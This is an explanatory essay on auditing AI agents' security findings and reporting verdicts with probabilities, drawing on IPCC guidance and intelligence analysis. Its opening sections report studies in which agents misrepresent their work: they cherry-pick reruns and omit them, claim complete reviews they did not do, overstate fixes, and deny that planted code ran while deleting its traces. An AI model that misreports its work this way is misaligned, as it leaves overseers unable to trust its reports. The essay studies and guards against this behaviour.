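In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) trained a simple algorithm that learns from rewards to influence a reader, and showed that Crawford and Sobel's interval equilibria are unstable under this kind of learning. In simulations, the algorithm gave all the highest values the same message and kept inflating the rest, so the meaning of its messages kept shifting. The algorithm and the reader still did better than in the best of those equilibria. However, this reader always knew the algorithm's current policy, while a maintainer has only past findings to go on.

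The model is therefore more useful as a warning about unverifiable claims than as a prediction of how many labels an agent will use. A recalibration curve can remove exaggeration only if the exaggeration has stayed the same since the team fitted the curve.

### How agents overstate their work

In the game, the exaggeration was a number that a reader could correct, but in written reports it is often an omission. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, with 3,000 hours of processor time each. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

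Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which makes a useless method look better if the agent reports the best run. The best of ten runs that differ only by chance averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. While working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some measures. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so an audit that checked only whether each sentence was true could have passed them.

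In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs. They asked 12 models to review collections of files and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file uncovered. The table shows how agents described those incomplete reviews in their reports, for all models together and for three of them individually.

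| | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 53% | 28% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 10% | 66% | 24% |

An audit that counted only explicit false claims would rank Grok-4.6 far ahead of Claude Opus 5. Counting silence as well reverses the order, because 76% of Grok's incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 59% of Opus's.

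The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew the review was unfinished. These rates come from five deliberately demanding tasks, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for appearing to finish, since a grader who sees only the final report may prefer a false claim of full coverage to an admission that coverage was incomplete. They didn't test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

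Overstatement is also common in everyday work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 37% of 435 reports sampled from real programming sessions contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent reported that a repair was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered the previous version. Dealing with such a claim took a median of about six minutes of recorded agent time, and an average of 13. Those figures exclude errors that no user noticed.

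### An audit in six steps

1. Save the reports, evidence and logs where the agent can't change them.
2. After the agent has finished, draw a random sample of findings from every verdict, including "checked, not found" and "could not check". Sixty from each is a reasonable start.
3. Have someone settle each finding before seeing the agent's verdict or probability.
4. Compare the report's account of the work with the logs. Look for missing failures, reruns and unread files as well as false statements.
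5. Calculate the hit rate of each verdict, with an interval.
6. Repeat the audit whenever the agent or its kind of task changes.

The first step matters because agents can alter the record. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents sometimes ran planted code without meaning to. In three of the 13 final reports that mentioned the security problem, agents denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed 2, 6 and 19 executions. Some agents had also deleted or overwritten the file the code left behind.

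A model can help with the third and fourth steps, but people should recheck some of its judgments. Yang and colleagues built a detector that caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model caught only 60% when they simply asked it to look for such claims. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a smaller model acting as judge accepted 37 of 63 claims that hand coding had found unsupported, so an audit that relied on it would have missed most of the overstatement.

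For the fifth step, the simple margin of error used earlier breaks down near 0 and 100%. If all 60 sampled findings are real, it gives 100% plus or minus nothing. The Wilson interval, which Smyth and colleagues use for their rates, avoids this. For an observed rate h in a sample of n, its 95% limits are

$$\frac{h + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

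If 54 of 60 "confirmed" findings are real, the hit rate is 90%, with an interval from 80 to 95%.

Suppose the reviewers find no real flaws among 60 "checked, not found" cases. If 5% of such cases hid a flaw, the chance of drawing 60 without one would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The team can therefore be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. This rate is the share of "not found" verdicts that are wrong, not the share of all real flaws that the agent missed, and 1,000 such verdicts could still hide nearly 50 flaws. Reviewers may also overlook the same flaws as the agent, so the team should plant some defects in known locations.

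### Signs of trouble between audits

In this invented example, a team audits an agent before and after a model update.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled "confirmed" | 150 | 300 |
| Real, out of 60 "confirmed" findings sampled | 54 (90%) | 42 (70%) |
| Labelled "could not check" | 200 | 20 |

A rise in "confirmed" findings is good news if their hit rate holds. Here it fell by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The hit rates imply about 135 real flaws among the first 150 confirmed findings and 210 among the later 300. The 150 extra confirmations added only about 75 real flaws, so the agent is now confirming findings that are about as likely to be false as real.

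Probabilities can also bunch up just above a cut-off. For example, if the report highlights everything at 80% or above, the agent might give 45 findings 80 to 82% but only five 77 to 79%. Some of that may be the usual preference for round numbers. To check, the team can rerun the agent on the same code with the cut-off in its instructions changed to 85%. If the cluster moves up with it, the agent is adjusting its numbers to the cut-off, and the team should remove the cut-off from the instructions and have a program apply it afterwards.

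The fall in "could not check" reports from 200 to 20 would be welcome if the team had just supplied the missing tools. If it hadn't, the team can test the agent by removing a necessary file or tool from a few tasks. If the agent reports "checked, not found" on those tasks, readers should treat its "checked, not found" verdicts as "could not check" until the team fixes the problem.

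## Writing a report that carries both a verdict and a probability

A team that has audited its agent can report each finding with a verdict and either a hit rate or a probability supported by past outcomes. Readers may still misunderstand the combination. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has paired ratings of evidence with likelihoods for more than two decades, and its authors disagree about what the pairs mean.

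### The IPCC's two scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to work through these steps:

1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high.
2. Combine the two ratings into a confidence level, from "very low" to "very high". A grid shows that confidence rises with both, but there is no formula.
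3. If the evidence supports a probability, give a number or a term from the panel's likelihood list.
4. Explain in the chapter how the evidence led to the judgment.

Under the guidance, authors usually publish either a confidence level or a likelihood. They should give an event a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may then omit the confidence level. In an audit report, the test of an agent's numbers serves a similar purpose to this confidence requirement. The guidance also warns authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

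The 2010 guidance was meant to make the IPCC's working groups report uncertainty more consistently. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), in the previous assessment the group on physical science mostly used likelihood, the group on the impacts of climate change used both likelihood and confidence, and the group on reducing emissions used a qualitative approach.

Confusion about confidence and likelihood continued after the new guidance. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 survey of IPCC authors. Of the physical scientists, 81% followed the guidance on confidence always or very often, compared with about half of the engineers and social scientists. The paper also cites interviews in which some authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a judgment about the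 quality of a likelihood estimate.

Authors in the survey gave the range of probabilities they would attach to each of four combinations of terms. This table shows how often their ranges fell inside the official ones, which are 66–100% for "likely" and 0–10% for "very unlikely".

| Combination | Ranges inside the official one |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
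| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The label "medium confidence" led the authors to give wider ranges, closer to 50%, although the guidance says that confidence is not a probability. That adjustment may be reasonable, but a reader who can't tell whether the writer has already made it may make it again.

An agent can reduce this risk by describing its evidence in words that don't sound like a point on a scale. A reader who sees "medium confidence" may lower the stated probability to account for it, but is less likely to do so after reading "The agent has not run an exploit".

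### How far another check might move the number

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) argue that "confidence" covers three separate things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much further investigation might change the estimate. They use two presidential decisions to show why the third matters.

In 2007, US analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria had a military purpose. But the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and President Bush decided not to strike, partly because the agencies could learn more by waiting. In 2011, two senior CIA officials put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan at 60% and 95%. The evidence was weaker than in the Syrian case and opinions differed more, but the agencies had run out of practical ways to learn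 more, and bin Laden might have left while they waited. President Obama ordered a raid on the compound.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also gave invented scenarios to 223 national security professionals, randomly varying the probability and all three aspects of confidence. Each aspect separately influenced how the professionals judged the proposed action. This suggests that readers can use these distinctions, but the experiment did not test whether doing so improves their decisions.

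In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis proposes giving a precise probability and its resilience, meaning how little it would change with more work. For example, a forecaster could say that the chance of a famine is 12% and that five more hours of work would probably move the figure by six points. Rounding 12% to 10% would hide the forecaster's best guess and introduce an error of one-sixth into any calculation that multiplies by it. Lewis accepts that this much detail is a waste of time when little depends on the number.

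Resilience helps a reader decide whether to test a finding before acting on it. Suppose a repair takes six hours and prevents a ten-hour loss, so the action threshold is 60%, and a finding stands at 50%. Without more information, the reader should ignore the finding, which loses five hours on average. If a half-hour test would settle the matter, the reader can run it and repair the flaw only if it is real, at an average cost of

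$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 6 = 3.5 \text{ hours}.$$

If the test could move the probability only to 45% or 55%, running it would waste half an hour, because the reader would ignore the finding either way. The agent should name the check it expects to change the probability, and a team can later compare the expected changes with the actual ones.

### Confidence triplets

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a different way to separate evidence from probability. It suggests replacing a single probability of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I).

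Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one bearing a star and two blank. The triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], because nobody has seen half of the sides. The probability comes from the known part alone:

$$p = \frac{C}{C+N} = \frac{1/6}{1/6 + 2/6} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The same probability can therefore come from different triplets. For the upload flaw, both [0.82, 0.18, 0] and [0.41, 0.09, 0.50] give 82%, but only the second shows that half of the relevant information is missing.

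The formula can overstate the probability when an agent has looked only for signs of a flaw. If the agent has found one weak clue and nothing against the claim, its triplet might be [0.05, 0, 0.95], which gives a probability of 100%. The base rate would be a much better estimate.

Combining triplets is also difficult. Suppose two independent experts report [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Dempster's rule, a standard method, removes the conflict between them and rescales the rest, which gives 4% certainty that the event will happen and no ignorance. Yager's rule, another standard method, counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives 3% certainty and 29% ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always best and that some produce paradoxes. He defends triplets mainly as an aid to communication.

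To report ignorance in an audit, a list of what the agent did not check is more useful than a score such as "Ignorance: 0.50". The maintainer can't tell from the score what to do next, as they can from the list, and nobody can later establish whether 0.50 was correct, whereas the list can be verified.

### The case for leaving one out

A report that gives only a verdict leaves readers less to misread. The IPCC survey shows that adding a second label can change how even experts interpret the first, and a maintainer who will run the test anyway gains little from a probability.

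Reporting only a probability avoids arbitrary cut-offs. Two findings can get different verdicts because one test finished and the other stopped just before the end, even if both flaws are almost equally likely to be real. With a number, each reader can apply their own threshold. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues also prefer a numerical range to a likelihood term when there is enough information to give a range.

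A designer who wants both can reduce misreading by giving each its own place in the report.

### The fields of one finding

| Field | Contents | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who can do what, and in which version | Agent |
| Verdict | One label from the fixed list | Program, from the recorded evidence |
| Observation | The test result or trace behind the verdict | Agent, with a link to the log |
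| Not checked | Steps that the agent skipped or could not finish | Agent |
| Hit rate | Real findings out of all resolved findings with this verdict | Program |
| Probability | A recalibrated number for this finding, if the agent's numbers have passed their test | Program |
| Next check | The quickest step that would settle the claim, and how long it takes | Agent |

The three sample findings below use the record from the earlier example of 200 candidate flaws. "Indicated" here means that a trace supports the claim but no test has run.

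The agent has confirmed the upload flaw:

> - Claim: An ordinary user of version 4.2 can write a file outside the upload directory by uploading a crafted archive.
> - Verdict: Confirmed.
> - Observation: A test uploaded such an archive to an unmodified copy of the application, and the file appeared in the configuration directory.
> - Not checked: The live server, where file permissions may block the write.
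> - Hit rate: 27 of 30 resolved findings with this verdict were real.
> - Probability: Not shown. The agent's probabilities have not passed their test.
> - Next check: Run the same test on a copy with the live server's permissions (20 minutes).

It has a lead on a flaw in the sign-up process:

> - Claim: Anyone on the internet can use the old sign-up address in version 4.2 to create an ordinary account without an invitation.
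> - Verdict: Indicated.
> - Observation: The old sign-up function creates an account without requiring an invitation code (signup.py, line 212).
> - Not checked: Whether the web server still passes requests to the old address (no test has run).
> - Hit rate: 11 of 70 resolved findings with this verdict were real.
> - Probability: Not shown, because the agent's numbers have not passed their test.
> - Next check: Send one sign-up request to a test server (5 minutes).

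It could not investigate a suspected crash:

> - Claim: An ordinary user of version 4.2 can crash the thumbnail converter by uploading a malformed image.
> - Verdict: Could not check.
> - Observation: A user reported such a crash, but the converter would not start because the agent lacked a licensed library.
> - Not checked: The agent completed neither a trace nor a test.
> - Hit rate: None yet for this verdict. Of all 200 earlier candidates, 40 were real.
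> - Probability: Not shown, because the agent's probabilities have not passed their test.
> - Next check: Supplying the library and rerunning the task would take 1 hour.

The base rate in the last finding is only a rough guide, because candidates that the agent can't check may differ from the rest.

If the agent's numbers pass their test on a larger sample, the probability line of the sign-up finding could read "40%".

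### Correcting a poor version

An agent without these fields might have reported the sign-up flaw in the six lines on the left.

| Poor line | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Confirmed: sign-up vulnerability." | No test has run, and the claim is too vague to settle. | "Indicated: anyone on the internet can create an ordinary account in version 4.2, without an invitation, through the old sign-up address." |
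| "Thorough analysis verified the issue." | The maintainer has nothing to look up. | "The old sign-up function creates an account without asking for an invitation code (signup.py, line 212)." |
| "No protections found." | The agent never looked at the web server's settings. | "The agent has not checked whether the web server still passes requests to the old address, and no test has run." |
| "We assess with high confidence that exploitation is very likely." | This mixes evidence with likelihood, and the verdict's record supports neither phrase. | "11 of 70 resolved findings with this verdict were real." |
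| "Risk score: 87.3%." | Nobody has defined the event, and the agent's numbers have not passed their test. | "Probability: not shown. The agent's numbers have not passed their test." |
| "Immediate action recommended." | The maintainer doesn't know which action to take. | "Send one sign-up request to a test server (5 minutes)." |

### One record for three readers

The upload flaw requires an ordinary account, which the sign-up flaw would let anyone get. Together, the two flaws would let an outsider write files on the server. An operator, a manager and a program each need different parts of this record.

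The operator of the live server needs an instruction, with the test result one click away:

> Act now: switch off archive uploads.

The sign-up finding should go to a maintainer instead, because even a five-minute check is too long for someone handling alarms.

A manager needs to know what is at stake and what to approve:

> If two flaws are both real, an outsider can write files on our server. A test has confirmed one of them, and 27 of the last 30 confirmed findings were real. A five-minute test would show whether the other is real. We recommend running it before Thursday's release.

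A program that combines findings needs the counts as numbers, with a list of the assumptions that the findings share. If the two findings are independent, the chance that both are real is

$$\frac{27}{30} \times \frac{11}{70} \approx 14\%.$$

If the findings are not independent, the chance could be from 6% to 16%. If the sign-up test succeeds, the program would replace 11 of 70 with 27 of 30, and the estimate for independent findings would rise to 81%.

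### Choosing the format

If the system stores every field, a designer only has to decide which ones each reader sees.

| Who reads? | Can they check the finding? | Have the agent's numbers passed? | Will findings be combined? | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, in seconds | Either | No | "Act now" or "check first", with a link to the evidence |
| Operator | Not in time | Either | No | A single alarm set at the operator's threshold, with everything else sent to a maintainer |
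| Maintainer | Yes | No | No | Claim, verdict, observation, what the agent did not check, hit rate and next check |
| Maintainer | Yes | Yes | No | The same, plus a probability for sorting findings within each verdict |
| Manager | No | No | No | The consequence, the verdict with its hit rate, and the decision needed |
| Manager | No | Yes | No | The consequence, the verdict, the probability, and the decision needed |
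| Program | No | No | Yes | Exact claim, verdict, hit count, sample size and shared assumptions |
| Program | No | Yes | Yes | Exact claim, verdict, unrounded probability and shared assumptions |
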